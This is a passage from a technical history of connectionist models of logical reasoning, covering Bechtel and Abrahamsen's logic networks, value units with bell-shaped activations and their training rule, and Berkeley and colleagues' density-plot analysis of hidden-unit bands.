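They first trained the network on one set for 3,000 epochs. In each epoch, the program presented every problem once, in random order, and adjusted the weights by backpropagation. An answer counted as correct if all three output units were on the right side of 0.5. By this standard the network learned all 192 problems. It then correctly answered 139 of the 192 problems in the second set. The chapter gives this as 76%, as does Bechtel's *Natural Deduction in Connectionist Systems* (1994), but 139 out of 192 is 72%, and 76% would be 146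 problems.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen next trained the network on both sets together for 5,000 epochs, after which it got all but four of the 384 problems right. On the third set, which they had not used in training, it got 161 of 192 right, or 84%.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen compared the first test score with a chance level of 12.5%, because three output units allow eight answers. That baseline is low, because a network could identify the form of two thirds of the problems from the connective alone. "Or" always means alternative syllogism and "not both" always means disjunctive syllogism, so for those problems it would have to guess only the validity. For "if, then" it would have to guess among four answers. Such a network would average (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 42%. Their network did much better than that on both tests, so it must have learned something about how the letters and signs fit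 together.

The generous cut-off at 0.5 made little difference to the scores, because the network's outputs were rarely near 0.5. When the network was wrong, its output was usually far from the target, such as 0.98 where the target was 0. Bechtel and Abrahamsen used this to explain why further training did not remove the last four errors. Backpropagation multiplies the error by the slope of the logistic function, which is a × (1 − a) for an activation a, so it may correct a large error less than a smaller one. At an activation of 0.98 the slope is only 0.0196, so an error of 0.98 produces a signal of about 0.019. A unit at 0.5 has a smaller error but produces a signal of 0.125.

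They wrote that the signal becomes 0 for a completely reversed answer, but a logistic unit never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so the signal only becomes very small. In LibreTexts' *The cross-entropy cost function*, a single unit starts with an output of 0.98 and a target of 0. It barely changes for about 150 epochs and then learns quickly. Training on the other problems also keeps changing the weights, which might eventually free a stuck answer. The LibreTexts remedy is to measure error by cross-entropy instead of squared error. The slope then cancels out of the calculation, and the signal at an output of 0.98 is 0.98, about fifty times as large. The four errors may reflect the training procedure more than any limit on what twenty hidden units can represent.

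### Completing an argument

A second network in the 1991 book had to fill in the missing part of a logic problem. Both the input and the output represented the whole argument, its form and its validity, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen set the input units for the missing part to a neutral 0.5. They trained the network on 384 problems, showing it each one 30,000 times, until it got 380 right.

On new problems, the network supplied the missing second premise or conclusion correctly in 125 of 128 cases. When the form and validity were missing, it got 34 of 64 problems wrong. Bechtel found this surprising because the first network did much better at the same judgement, but he still called the result far better than chance. The network's accuracy of 47% is only slightly above the 42% that the connective alone would give if the 64 problems were evenly spread over the connectives.

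The structure of the problems suggests why filling in a line was easier. When the conclusion was missing, the second premise was enough to determine it, and the form and validity repeated the same information. When the form and validity were missing, the network had to work them out by comparing letters and signs.

### Reasoning as pattern recognition

Bechtel and Abrahamsen concluded that human skill in formal reasoning might rest on pattern recognition, which people learn gradually, as a network does. Howard Margolis had argued in 1987 that all thinking consists of recognising patterns, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen saw networks as a way to test that idea. On their view, a person can work correctly with the written or spoken symbols of logic without a mental mechanism that manipulates internal symbols.

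Bechtel and Abrahamsen noted that the network, like the students, needed a great deal of practice and correction, and that by the end of training it performed about as well overall as an average student. Neither similarity is strong evidence, because any network trained by backpropagation learns gradually, and its final score depends on the number of hidden units and the length of training, which the modellers chose. A closer test would be whether the network made the students' characteristic mistake of confusing modus ponens with affirming the consequent, but in the chapter they compared only overall accuracy.

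Bechtel and Abrahamsen also conceded large differences between the network and students. The first stage of training alone took 576,000 trials, whereas even slow students need only a few hundred. They explained that students already know what a sentence is, have some idea of what "if" and "or" mean, and can divide an argument into premises and a conclusion. The network had to discover all such divisions from strings of 14 digits. They said they wanted only to show that a network can solve logic problems as pattern recognition tasks, not to produce a precise simulation.

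The training procedure contained no rules of logic, but the trained weights might still carry out something equivalent to them. Bechtel and Abrahamsen acknowledged that they could not say exactly how the network solved the problems without a detailed analysis of its hidden units, "which we have not performed". McCloskey's complaint therefore applied to the network. Its success showed that the task could be learned, but could not yet support one account of reasoning over another.

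Logistic hidden units can be interpretable on this task. *Functional localization and double dissociations* (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) reports an experiment in which a logistic network with a single layer of nine hidden units was trained on the same problems, and the hidden units were then removed one at a time. Without one of them, the network still solved every "not both" problem but failed 167 of the 192 "or" problems. Removing another had the opposite effect: the network solved every "or" problem but failed 144 of the 192 "not both" problems. Networks with different starting weights can divide the task differently among their hidden units, so these results do not show what the hidden units of the 1991 network did.

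### A network that constructs proofs

Bechtel doubted that experts plan much when they write proofs. Judging a short argument may look like pattern recognition, while writing a proof seems to need planning because many permitted steps lead nowhere. But when students asked Bechtel why he had taken a particular step, he suspected that he was making up the reasons he gave and had simply seen what to do.

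In 1994 Bechtel tested the idea with a network that produced one line of a proof at a time. From the premises "p or q", "if q, then r" and "not p", for example, it had to derive q, then r, then the conclusion "r or s". Its 104 input units formed eight groups of 13, which represented the desired conclusion, the premises and the lines completed so far. It had 20 hidden units, and its 13 output units represented the next line. This time each letter and connective had its own unit. After each step Bechtel supplied the correct line, whatever the network had produced, so that one mistake would not affect the rest of the proof.

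The 1,008 proofs followed 14 patterns, with different letters and three orders of the premises. The network learned the 756 training proofs within 500 epochs and got 767 of the 936 steps (82%) right in the other 252 proofs. If Bechtel had counted the most active letter unit as the answer, the score would have been 90.5%. A larger version with 40 hidden units, trained on more proofs with negated letters, got 198 of 252 steps (79%) right in proofs that followed six new patterns.

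Bechtel used these results to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. Someone who multiplies large numbers on paper needs to recognise only small products such as 2 × 3, because the written digits record the rest. Bechtel suggested that thought may similarly get its systematic character from the structure of external symbols, including those of natural language, while the mind that reads and writes them only recognises patterns.

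The network's errors are a problem for this proposal. Most of them fell into clusters, which Bechtel read as a sign that the network was sensitive to logical structure and had merely learned some wrong generalisations. But in one cluster, where the first step should have been D, the network failed in 14 of 24 proofs and never failed when the premises came in one particular order. A reasoner who understood that "p or q" and "not p" give q would draw that conclusion whichever letter q was and whichever premise came first. The errors look more like those of a network that had learned particular letters in particular positions, which is close to the lack of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted. Bechtel doubted that the network could handle a fifth letter. Its proofs also included no indirect arguments or sentences nested inside other sentences.

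The philosopher John Nolt raised a related objection to an early version, which used only six patterns and a fixed order of premises. He showed that three principles based on the positions of statements, not on logic, could account for its success. Bechtel responded by adding patterns and changing the order of the premises. Nolt's principles could no longer explain the network's success, but other shortcuts remained possible. Bechtel considered analysing the weights but thought it would be "quite difficult", since the version with twenty hidden units had 2,340 of them. He also warned that researchers who looked inside networks only for equivalents of symbolic operations might miss what was most worth seeing. Berkeley and colleagues looked inside a different network trained on the 576 arguments and reported finding rules.

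## Value units and how they are trained, 1992

Berkeley and colleagues built their network from value units, which Dawson and D. P. Schopflocher had introduced in a 1992 paper on pattern classification. A value unit computes its net input as a logistic unit does, but it uses a bell-shaped curve instead of the logistic one, so Dawson and Schopflocher had to change backpropagation to train it.

### A bell-shaped activation function

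A value unit computes its activation as

activation = exp(−π(net input − μ)²),

where exp is the exponential function and μ (mu) is a number that the unit learns along with its weights. As Dawson (2008), in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning*, explains, the activation is 1 when the net input equals μ and falls towards 0 as the net input moves away in either direction. It falls quickly. At a distance of 0.25 from μ the activation is 0.82, at 0.5 it is 0.46, at 1 it is 0.04, and at 2 it is about 0.0000035.

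A logistic unit has practically the same activation at net inputs of 6 and 600, an example from *Artificial Neural Networks and Music*. In a value unit with μ at 6, a net input of 6 would produce an activation of 1, and a net input of 600 would produce an activation of 0. A researcher who sees an activation above 0.95 in a value unit therefore knows that its net input is within 0.13 of μ. In a logistic unit, the same activation could come from any net input above about 2.9.

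The name "value unit" comes from Dana Ballard's 1986 theory of the cerebral cortex, in which each unit stands for a particular value of some quantity. One unit might respond to vertical lines and another to lines at a slight angle. Dawson and Schopflocher's units are tuned in a more abstract sense, because each responds to a particular value of its own net input, which quite different input patterns can produce. Dawson also took from Ballard the term "integration device", which he uses for logistic units.

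### Exclusive-or with a single unit

One value unit can solve the exclusive-or problem (deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on) without any hidden units. If both weights are 1 and μ is 1, the net input is the number of active inputs, and the unit responds only when that number is one. Dawson also trained a single value unit on the problem. After 50 sweeps through the four patterns, it had weights of −0.87 and −0.87 and a μ of −0.86, which is nearly the same solution with all the signs reversed. The table gives the activations for both solutions.

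| First input | Second input | Correct output | Activation, set by hand | Activation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

A single logistic unit cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR), which requires it to turn on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose the unit turns on whenever its net input exceeds a threshold. The threshold must be above 0, because the unit has to stay off when both inputs are off. Each weight must exceed the threshold, because either input alone has to turn the unit on. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, so the unit wrongly turns on when both inputs are on. According to Dawson, such a unit can get at most three of the four patterns right, however long it is trained.

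The reason is easier to see in a diagram where the two inputs are the coordinates of a point. The four patterns are then the corners of a square, and the two that need an output of 1 are at opposite corners. All points with the same net input lie on a straight line, and different net inputs give parallel lines. A logistic unit is on for everything on one side of one such line. Problems that a single line can solve are called linearly separable. This one is not, because no line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two. A value unit is on in a strip between two parallel lines. With the weights set by hand, its activation is above 0.5 where the sum of the inputs is between 0.53 and 1.47, a diagonal strip that contains just the two correct corners. With more inputs, the lines become planes, and a pattern turns the unit on if it falls between them.

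Exclusive-or also appears in research on animal learning. An animal can learn to respond to a tone or to a light but not to both together. The best-known mathematical model of conditioning cannot explain this, because in that model two signals that each produce a response should produce a stronger one together. Dawson noted that this task matches exclusive-or only if the training also includes the case with neither signal. Without that case, a single line can separate the two patterns that call for a response from the one that does not. He used the value unit to show that a network can learn the full task without hidden units.

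A value unit can solve some problems that a logistic unit cannot, but its strip also prevents it from solving some that a logistic unit can. To compute ordinary "or", a unit has to turn on for three corners of the square and stay off for the fourth. This is easy for a logistic unit, but a value unit has to fit all three corners into its strip. With both weights at 0.6 and μ at 0.9, it gives 0.75 for the three and 0.08 for the fourth. No choice of weights and μ brings the three above 0.9 while keeping the fourth below 0.1, the standard that Dawson, Perez and Sylvestre (2020) required of their networks in *Artificial Neural Networks Solve Musical Problems With Fourier Phase Spaces*.

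### Radial basis functions

Value units differ from the units of radial basis function networks, which often have a bell-shaped activation function too. Each unit in those networks has a centre, which is a point in the input space. Wettschereck and Dietterich, who tested several versions on NETtalk's pronunciation task, describe the basic method as computing the distance from a new example to each centre. The unit's activation depends on that distance, so with two inputs it is high inside a circle around the centre. A value unit instead responds to patterns anywhere along its strip, however far apart they are.

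One radial basis function unit cannot solve exclusive-or. Wherever its centre is, the squared distances to one pair of opposite corners of the input square add up to the same total as the squared distances to the other pair, so the corners of one pair cannot both be closer to the centre than both corners of the other. Two units can solve the problem, with one centred on each corner where exclusive-or is true. Radial basis function units and value units also have to be interpreted differently, because strong activity in a radial basis function unit means that the input resembles a particular example in every respect, while strong activity in a value unit means only that one weighted sum has a particular value.

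### Why ordinary backpropagation fails

Backpropagation was developed on the assumption that activation always rises with net input, as Medler and Dawson, in *Using Redundancy to Improve the Performance of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out. The calculus works for any smooth curve, but the shape of the bell causes a practical problem. Backpropagation multiplies the error by the slope of the activation function, which for a value unit is

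slope = −2π × (net input − μ) × activation.

Far from μ, the activation is almost 0, and so is the slope. Suppose an output unit has a μ of 1 and receives a single active input through a weight of 3. Its net input is 3, which is 2 away from μ, so its activation is about 0.0000035. If the target is 1, the error is almost as large as it can be, but the slope is only about −0.00004. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight falls by about 0.000004.

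A logistic unit also learns slowly when it is badly wrong, as Bechtel and Abrahamsen found, but its slope at a distance of 2 from its midpoint is still 0.1. The problem is worse for a value unit that should be on for only a few patterns. If its net input has drifted away from μ for every pattern, it outputs 0 for all of them. It is then correct for most of the training set, and the patterns it gets wrong produce almost no correction.

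Dawson and Schopflocher solved this by adding a second term to the error that training reduces. In Dawson's later account, the total error is

E = Σ (target − activation)² + Σ target × (net input − μ)²,

where both sums run over all training patterns and all output units. The first term is the usual squared error. The second measures how far the net input is from μ, and since targets are either 0 or 1, it counts only for patterns that should turn the unit on. If it applied to every pattern, it would pull them all towards μ and turn the unit on for everything.

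The resulting procedure is known as the modified generalized delta rule, after Rumelhart and colleagues' name for their own rule. Each weight changes by

learning rate × (δ − ε) × activation of the sending unit,

where δ = (target − activation) × slope is the ordinary error signal and ε = target × (net input − μ) comes from the new term. In the example, ε is 2, so the weight falls by 0.2, from 3 to 2.8. The unit adjusts μ by the same amount in the opposite direction, from 1 to 1.2, because μ is subtracted from the net input. The distance between them shrinks from 2 to 1.6 in one step. After seven presentations of this pattern alone, the activation is 0.93. With ordinary backpropagation it would still be practically 0.

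As the net input approaches μ, the slope becomes large enough for the ordinary signal, δ, to contribute. But the new term, ε, keeps moving the net input towards μ even when the output is nearly right. At a distance of 0.1 from μ, the activation is 0.97 and ε is about five times as large as δ. The rule therefore pushes all the patterns that should turn an output unit on towards the same net input. A logistic unit's training doesn't do this, because any sufficiently large net input turns the unit on.

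The new term does not remove every flat spot. If the target is 0 and the net input is exactly μ, the activation is 1, which is completely wrong, but the slope and ε are both 0. This flat spot is less serious because the changes made for other patterns will usually move the net input or μ, and the slope then pushes them further apart.

Hidden units have no targets, so the new term affects them only through the signals sent back from the output units. Backpropagation multiplies those signals by the hidden unit's slope, so a hidden unit whose net input is far from μ on every pattern can still stop learning. This may be why modellers started value units with small weights. Medler and Dawson chose random starting weights between −1 and 1, and Dawson and colleagues chose them between −0.1 and 0.1. Both groups started every μ at 0 so that the first net inputs would be close to μ.

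### How much faster value units learn

Medler and Dawson compared the two kinds of unit on two problems. In the parity problem, the network must report whether an odd number of its inputs are on, which with two inputs is exclusive-or. In the encoder problem, one of 4, 8 or 16 inputs is on, and the network must reproduce the pattern at its outputs after passing it through only 2, 3 or 4 hidden units. Medler and Dawson trained ten networks of each kind on each problem for at most 30,000 sweeps, and required every output to be within 0.05 of its target.

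| Problem | Logistic: networks that learned | Logistic: median sweeps | Value units: networks that learned | Value units: median sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 3 inputs | 8 of 10 | 2,599 | 10 of 10 | 81 |
| Parity, 5 inputs | 2 of 10 | 6,943 | 9 of 10 | 258 |
| Parity, 7 inputs | 0 of 10 | – | 8 of 10 | 2,744 |
| Parity, 9 inputs | 0 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 | 5,848 |
| Encoder, 4 inputs | 10 of 10 | 1,399 | 10 of 10 | 545 |
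| Encoder, 8 inputs | 9 of 10 | 3,377 | 10 of 10 | 775 |
| Encoder, 16 inputs | 6 of 10 | 7,177 | 10 of 10 | 944 |

Medler and Dawson (1994), in *Training redundant artificial neural networks*, report the same medians for parity with three, five and seven inputs, but they report three successful logistic networks rather than two for five inputs.

The comparison was not quite even, because the logistic networks started with weights between −5 and 5 and the value unit networks with weights between −1 and 1. In another experiment in the conference paper, logistic networks with the smaller starting weights all learned three-input parity, in a median of 1,214 sweeps. That is half the figure in the table but still fifteen times as many as the value units needed. The smaller weights did not help with five-input parity, which none of the ten logistic networks learned.

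A logistic network with as many hidden units as inputs can solve parity by counting, so the logistic networks failed because of how they were trained. Medler and Dawson combined five copies of a logistic network and trained another unit to weigh their answers. All ten networks built this way learned nine-input parity, in a median of 1,378 sweeps. Value units combined in the same way were still faster, with a median of 918 sweeps.

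Value units also suit parity unusually well. Rumelhart and colleagues' network for four inputs used four logistic hidden units, but two hidden value units are enough if all the weights are 1. One has a μ of 1 and responds when one input is on, and the other has a μ of 3 and responds when three are on. An output value unit with a μ of 1 then gives almost exactly 1 when an odd number of inputs are on and less than 0.08 when an even number are. *Artificial Neural Networks and Music* claims more broadly that value unit networks tend to need fewer hidden units on complex problems, but it gives no figures.

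Dawson and Medler listed two more advantages, better generalisation and better "scaling up" to larger problems. The encoder results support the second claim. When the number of inputs rose from 4 to 16, median training time rose fivefold for the logistic networks but did not quite double for the value units. On the parity problem, however, the value units' training time rose about seventyfold between three and nine inputs. Neither problem can test generalisation, because the training sets contained every pattern.

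### Why activations might form clusters

In *Artificial Neural Networks and Music*, Dawson says value units are easier to interpret because each one is tuned to particular combinations of features, whereas a logistic unit turns on when enough features are present. The practical benefit came from the clusters, or bands, that Berkeley and colleagues found in the activations of hidden value units. The activation function may explain why these bands form.

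When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the net input is the sum of the weights from the active inputs. If some weights are equal or opposite, many patterns have the same sum. Suppose a value unit has a μ of 0 and four inputs with weights of 0.4, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.4. The 16 possible patterns produce only three activations: 1.00 for six patterns, 0.60 for eight and 0.13 for two. The six patterns in the first group have as many active inputs with positive weights as with negative ones. The unit gives the same activation to sums of 0.4 and −0.4 because the bell is symmetrical.

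The steepness of the bell makes such groups easier to see. Where the bell is steepest, a difference of 0.1 in net input changes the activation by about 0.15, compared with at most 0.025 in a logistic unit. But the bell is flat at its peak and in its tails, so net inputs very close to μ all give activations near 1, and those far from μ all give activations near 0.

The shape of the curve does not fully explain the bands. A logistic unit with the same four weights and no bias would also produce clusters, five of them, at activations between 0.31 and 0.69. If a value unit had 14 unrelated weights, a few hundred patterns could produce a few hundred different sums, and the activations between the two ends would be scattered. Clear bands therefore also depend on training producing weights that are equal, opposite or otherwise matched.

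All the patterns that should turn a value unit on must produce nearly the same net input. Training therefore pushes the weights that each pattern activates toward nearly the same total. In Dawson's trained exclusive-or unit, the two weights were equal to two decimal places. By contrast, a logistic unit could learn "or" equally well with weights of 5 and 8. This explanation is not a proof, and it applies most directly to output units, whose targets specify which patterns belong together. Berkeley and colleagues interpreted bands in hidden units, which have no targets.

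## Explaining the logic network with density plots, 1995

Berkeley, Dawson, Medler, Schopflocher and Hornsby trained a network of value units on Bechtel and Abrahamsen's logic problems and explained how it worked in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (1995). Like the 1991 network, theirs had 14 input units and 3 output units, but it had one layer of ten hidden units instead of two layers of ten. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, their network had 170 weights and the 1991 network had 270.

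Unlike Bechtel and Abrahamsen, Berkeley and colleagues trained their network on all 576 problems. Its success therefore provides no evidence about how it would handle new arguments, but they could examine its response to every problem.

### The five steps

Berkeley later set out the method as a recipe:

1. Train a network of value units on the problem.
2. Freeze the weights, present every training pattern again, and record the activation of every hidden unit.
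3. Draw a jittered density plot for each hidden unit.
4. Mark the bands in each plot.
5. Find the definite features of each band.

For the logic network, the second step gives 576 activations for each of ten hidden units, or 5,760 numbers. Berkeley likened this step to recording from single cells in a brain, and Dawson and Medler called it "wiretapping".

A jittered density plot displays all the activations of one hidden unit. It has one dot for each input pattern, and the dot's horizontal position is the activation that the pattern produces. The vertical position is random and only keeps the dots apart. Otherwise, 192 patterns with the same activation would look like a single dot. The technique came from statistics, where Chambers, Cleveland, Kleiner and Tukey had described it in 1983.

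A unit whose activations were spread evenly between 0 and 1 would produce a uniform cloud of dots. In the plots for hidden value units, the dots often gather into vertical stripes, or bands, separated by empty space. Berkeley and colleagues labelled the bands A, B, C and so on, starting from the lowest activation. According to Dawson and Medler, the group did not find that logistic units typically produced banded plots.

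The last step is to find the definite features of each band, which are the properties that all of its input patterns share. A unary definite feature is an input bit with the same value in every pattern in the band. A binary definite feature is a pair of bits that are always equal or always opposite.

Simple statistics are enough to find both kinds. If the mean of an input bit across the band is exactly 0 or 1, the bit never varies. If two bits do vary, a correlation of 1 means they are always equal and a correlation of −1 means they are always opposite. With 14 input bits, there are 14 means and 91 correlations to check for each band. Gunay (2000), in the manual for a program that does this analysis, describes a display that gives the means and a colour-coded table of all the correlations.

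The researcher then translates the bits back into logic. Since each letter takes two input units, "these two letters are the same" appears in the statistics as two binary features, one for the letters' first bits and one for their second bits. "These two letters are different" does not appear, because different letters can still share a bit, as A (01) and C (11) do.

### Hidden unit 8 and the connective

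The plot for hidden unit 8 had three clearly separate bands, each containing exactly a third of the problems. The two input units for the connective (units 3 and 4, counting from 0) had constant values within each band.

| Band | Problems | Mean activation | Connective bits | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | 0 1 | The connective is "or" |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | 1 1 | The connective is "if, then" |
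| C | 192 | 0.82 | 1 0 | The connective is "not both" |

The training set contains 192 problems with each connective, so band A holds all the "or" problems and no others, and each of the other two bands likewise holds only the problems with its connective, and all of them. Berkeley called the unit a connective detector.

Two weights are enough to produce these bands. Suppose that μ, the net input to which the unit responds most, is 0, and that the weights from the first and second connective bits are 0.25 and −1.06. These are illustrative values, not the published weights. An "or" problem turns on only the second bit, so the net input is −1.06 and the activation is exp(−π × 1.06²), or 0.03. An "if, then" problem turns on both bits, giving a net input of −0.81 and an activation of 0.13. A "not both" problem turns on only the first bit, giving a net input of 0.25 and an activation of 0.82.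 With weights of 0.22 and −1.09 and a μ of −0.03, the middle activation would also match the reported mean of 0.11.

The illustration assumes that the other twelve inputs have no effect. In the trained unit, their weights must have been small or nearly cancelled out, because every letter and every combination of signs occurs with every connective. A large weight from one letter bit would have split each band in two.

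Berkeley pointed out in *Connectionism Reconsidered* that anyone could have predicted the network would need to respond to the connective in order to tell, for example, an invalid modus ponens argument from a valid disjunctive syllogism. Eight of the ten hidden units responded to the connective in some way, but nobody could have predicted that one of them, Unit 8, would encode the connective and almost nothing else. Unit 8, the connective detector, is a useful check on the method because the method found something that had to be somewhere in the network.

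### Hidden unit 7 and two sides of the bell

Hidden unit 7 responded to the connective in combination with a negation. Its activations clustered near 0.06, 0.54 and 0.99. For "not both" problems, its activation was near 0.99 when the second proposition (apparently the second half of the first premise) was positive and near 0.06 when it was negated. For "if, then" and "or" problems, it was near 0.54 either way.

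The negation bit has only one weight, so turning it on changes the net input by the same amount whatever the connective is. But the activation drops by 0.93 for "not both" problems and does not change for the others.

The symmetry of the bell can explain this. An activation of 0.54 occurs at two net inputs, one 0.44 below μ and one 0.44 above it. If the negation bit has a weight of 0.88, turning it on moves the net input from the lower value to the higher one, so the activation stays the same despite the large change in net input.

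The same weight should then account for the "not both" problems. An activation of 0.99 means the net input is about 0.06 from μ. Adding 0.88 moves it to 0.94 from μ, which gives the reported activation of 0.06. As another illustration, weights of 0 for the first connective bit, −0.50 for the second and 0.88 for the negation bit, with a μ of −0.06, produce all three bands.

| Connective | Second proposition | Net input − μ | Activation |
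|---|---|---|---|
| "Not both" | Positive | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| "Not both" | Negated | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| "If, then" or "or" | Positive | −0.44 | 0.54 |
| "If, then" or "or" | Negated | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The definite feature of the middle band is also simpler than its description in words, because it is a single constant input bit. The codes for "if, then" (11) and "or" (01) both have a 1 in the second position, whereas the code for "not both" (10) has a 0.

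A density plot of activations cannot show that the middle band consists of two groups of problems on opposite sides of the bell. *Observing Hidden Unit Activations*, another part of the software manual, describes plotting the net inputs instead, which would separate the two groups. The output units receive only the activation, so both groups have the same effect on them, but a researcher who wants to know how unit 7 produces that activation from its inputs needs to see the groups separately.

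### Hidden unit 3 and a band without features

Units 7 and 8 are easy to describe in a phrase. Berkeley warned that unit 8 was not typical, because most hidden units had bands with complicated sets of features that differed from band to band. He gave hidden unit 3 as an example.

| Band | Problems | Median activation | Definite features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 456 | 0.00 | None |
| B | 12 | 0.81 | The connective is "or"; the first letter is negated; the second premise repeats the second letter; the conclusion repeats the first letter; neither the second premise nor the conclusion is negated |
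| C | 108 (printed as 86) | 0.99 | The second premise repeats the second letter; the conclusion repeats the first letter |

Berkeley's table gives 86 problems for band C, but the three bands would then contain only 554 of the 576 problems. The correct figure is probably 108, which brings the total to 576. If a unit responds to whether letters match but not to which letters they are, problems should fall into a band in groups of twelve, one problem for each pair of letters. The counts for the other two bands, 456 and 12, are multiples of 12, and so is 108, but 86 is not.

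The features of band B describe a single kind of invalid alternative syllogism, such as "Not A or B; B; therefore A". The argument is invalid because B could be true without A. There are twelve problems of this kind, one for each pair of letters, so the features identify the band completely.

Band C is different because its definite features are true of every problem in the band but also of many problems that hardly activate the unit. In half of the 576 problems, the second premise repeats the second letter and the conclusion repeats the first. If band C holds 108 of these 288 problems, then band B holds 12 and band A holds the remaining 168. Something else about the signs or the connective must determine which of the 288 are in band C. It is not a single bit or a matching pair of bits, because the analysis would have found either one.

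A definite feature is thus a necessary condition for being in a band. Establishing whether it is also sufficient requires counting all the problems that have the feature. It is sufficient for unit 8 but not for the highest band of unit 3.

A value unit can detect matching letters if its weights make their contributions cancel. For example, μ could be 0, with weights of 1 and 2 from the two bits of the second letter and weights of −1 and −2 from the corresponding bits of the second premise. When the letters match, the net input is 0 and the activation is 1. When they differ, the net input is at least 1 away from 0, so the activation is at most 0.04. Rumelhart and colleagues' symmetry network also used weights that cancel, but it needed two logistic hidden units where one value unit is enough.

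The lowest band of unit 3 contains 79% of the problems and has no definite features. Berkeley and colleagues often found such bands near zero and concluded that they contained all the patterns that the unit's other bands were not sensitive to. This makes sense for a bell-shaped function, because any net input far from μ gives an activation near 0, whatever combination of inputs produced it.

A band without definite features can still carry information. If band C contains 108 problems, then band A contains all 288 problems in which the second premise repeats the first letter and 168 of those in which it repeats the second. An activation near 0 therefore raises the probability that the second premise repeats the first letter from 50% to 63%. Definite features cannot express this because they include only properties with no exceptions.

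### From bands to rules

The network's answer depends on all ten hidden units together, so Berkeley and colleagues looked at which combinations of bands went with which kinds of argument. They found that every valid modus ponens problem produced the same combination:

| Hidden unit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band | A | A | B | A | A | A | A | B | B | A |

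Berkeley's explanation of the list puts unit 1 in band B, which appears to be a mistake. Units 7 and 8 are in the bands expected for an "if, then" problem, and unit 3 is in its band that has no features.

The 48 valid modus ponens problems come from twelve pairs of letters and four combinations of signs. "If A, then B; A; therefore B" and "If not D, then C; not D; therefore C" have different inputs but produce nearly the same activations in the ten hidden units, so the output units give the same answer. The hidden layer largely removes the differences between letters. Bechtel's proof network, by contrast, made some errors that depended on particular letters, but he tested it on proofs outside its training set, while this network was tested only on its training problems.

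To turn the combination into a rule, Berkeley and colleagues examined the properties associated with its bands. The result was close to the textbook rule:

| Condition for a valid modus ponens argument | Textbook rule | Network's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The connective is "if, then" | Yes | Yes |
| The second premise repeats the first letter | Yes | Yes |
| The second premise has the same sign as the first letter | Yes | Yes |
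| The conclusion repeats the second letter | Yes | Yes |
| The conclusion has the same sign as the second letter | Yes | No |

The network's rule omits the last condition, which checks the sign of the conclusion. Berkeley attributed this to the restricted training set. In these problems the two premises always determine the conclusion, so the first three conditions in the table already pick out exactly the 48 valid modus ponens problems.

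A problem such as "If A, then B; A; therefore not B" would reveal the difference. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's twelve forms do not include it. A network that followed the rule in the table would classify it as a valid modus ponens argument, although its conclusion contradicts its premises.

By the same reasoning, the network does not need the fourth condition either. Whenever the second premise repeats the first letter, the conclusion repeats the second letter, so if one of these properties is a definite feature of a band, the other must be too, even if the unit has no weights from the conclusion. The definite features would be the same whether the network checks both properties or only one. The missing sign condition is more informative. The sign of the conclusion matches in all 48 problems, so anyone who computed definite features directly from those problems would have included it. Its absence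 suggests that Berkeley and colleagues built the rule from the features of the individual bands, which also contain other problems.

Some of the network's other rules do not appear in any logic textbook. One, a default, classified an argument as a valid alternative syllogism if its connective was "or" and no other salient features marked it as an exception. The textbook rule requires the second premise to deny one of the two alternatives and the conclusion to assert the other.

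The network could use hidden unit 3 to recognise an exception. All twelve problems in the unit's band B are invalid "or" arguments, so an activation near 0.81 could override the default for them. Other units would have to handle the remaining 84 invalid "or" problems.

The default works because every "or" argument in the training set is either a valid alternative syllogism or an invalid argument of one of two specific forms, so a network that recognises the invalid forms can accept everything else. Outside that set, the default is unreliable. The network would not reject "A or B; C; therefore D" unless one of its hidden units happened to respond to the unfamiliar combination of letters.

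In *Connectionism Reconsidered*, Berkeley emphasised the network's similarity to classical logic. He noted that many of its rules were close to those of natural deduction and suggested that "perhaps the traditional rules of inference are the only way of successfully determining validity". The default rule is evidence against that suggestion, at least for these 576 problems, because the network classified them successfully with a rule that no logician would accept. Dawson, Medler and Berkeley (1997), in *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations*, argued that a network can look very classical on the inside and still yield a cognitive theory of its own. (Whether its bands should count as symbols became a separate dispute.)

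### Where the method needs judgement

Most of the procedure is mechanical. Two researchers with the same trained network would record the same activations, and they would find the same definite features if they agreed on the bands, but they might not agree. Berkeley called identifying the number and extent of the bands arguably the most crucial step. In the *Banding Analysis* section of Gunay's manual, the user chooses the bands by hand from the density plot.

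The choice affects how a researcher would interpret hidden unit 8. Its two lower bands have means of 0.03 and 0.11, which are close together on a scale from 0 to 1. If a researcher treated them as one band, it would contain 384 problems with one definite feature, a 1 in the second connective bit. The unit would then look like a detector for "not both" instead of all three connectives.

Both descriptions are true of the activations, but the better description of the unit's role depends on how the output units use it. Switching from "or" to "not both" changes the unit's contribution to an output unit's net input by 0.79 times the connecting weight, while switching from "or" to "if, then" changes it by only 0.08 times that weight. The smaller difference might still matter if the weight is large, but the density plot alone doesn't show whether it does.

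Dividing the dots too finely causes the opposite problem. Smaller bands tend to have more definite features, and a band with only one pattern has 14 of them, since none of its bits can vary. If the inputs were 14 random bits, a band of five patterns would have about six definite features by chance, while a band of twelve would have one only about 5% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because the logic problems are not random. Still, they show that a long list of features means little when a band is small. This objection does not apply to the large bands of unit 8. It also does not apply to the twelve-problem band of unit 3, because that band's features pick out those twelve problems and no others.

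The group reported that they could interpret almost all of the bands. However, the bands of two of the ten hidden units had no interpretation, and some units with interpretable bands also had a band near zero with no definite features. Describing such a band as everything the unit ignores explains why it exists, but does not identify a property that its members share. If the group counted these bands as interpreted, their claim is somewhat generous.

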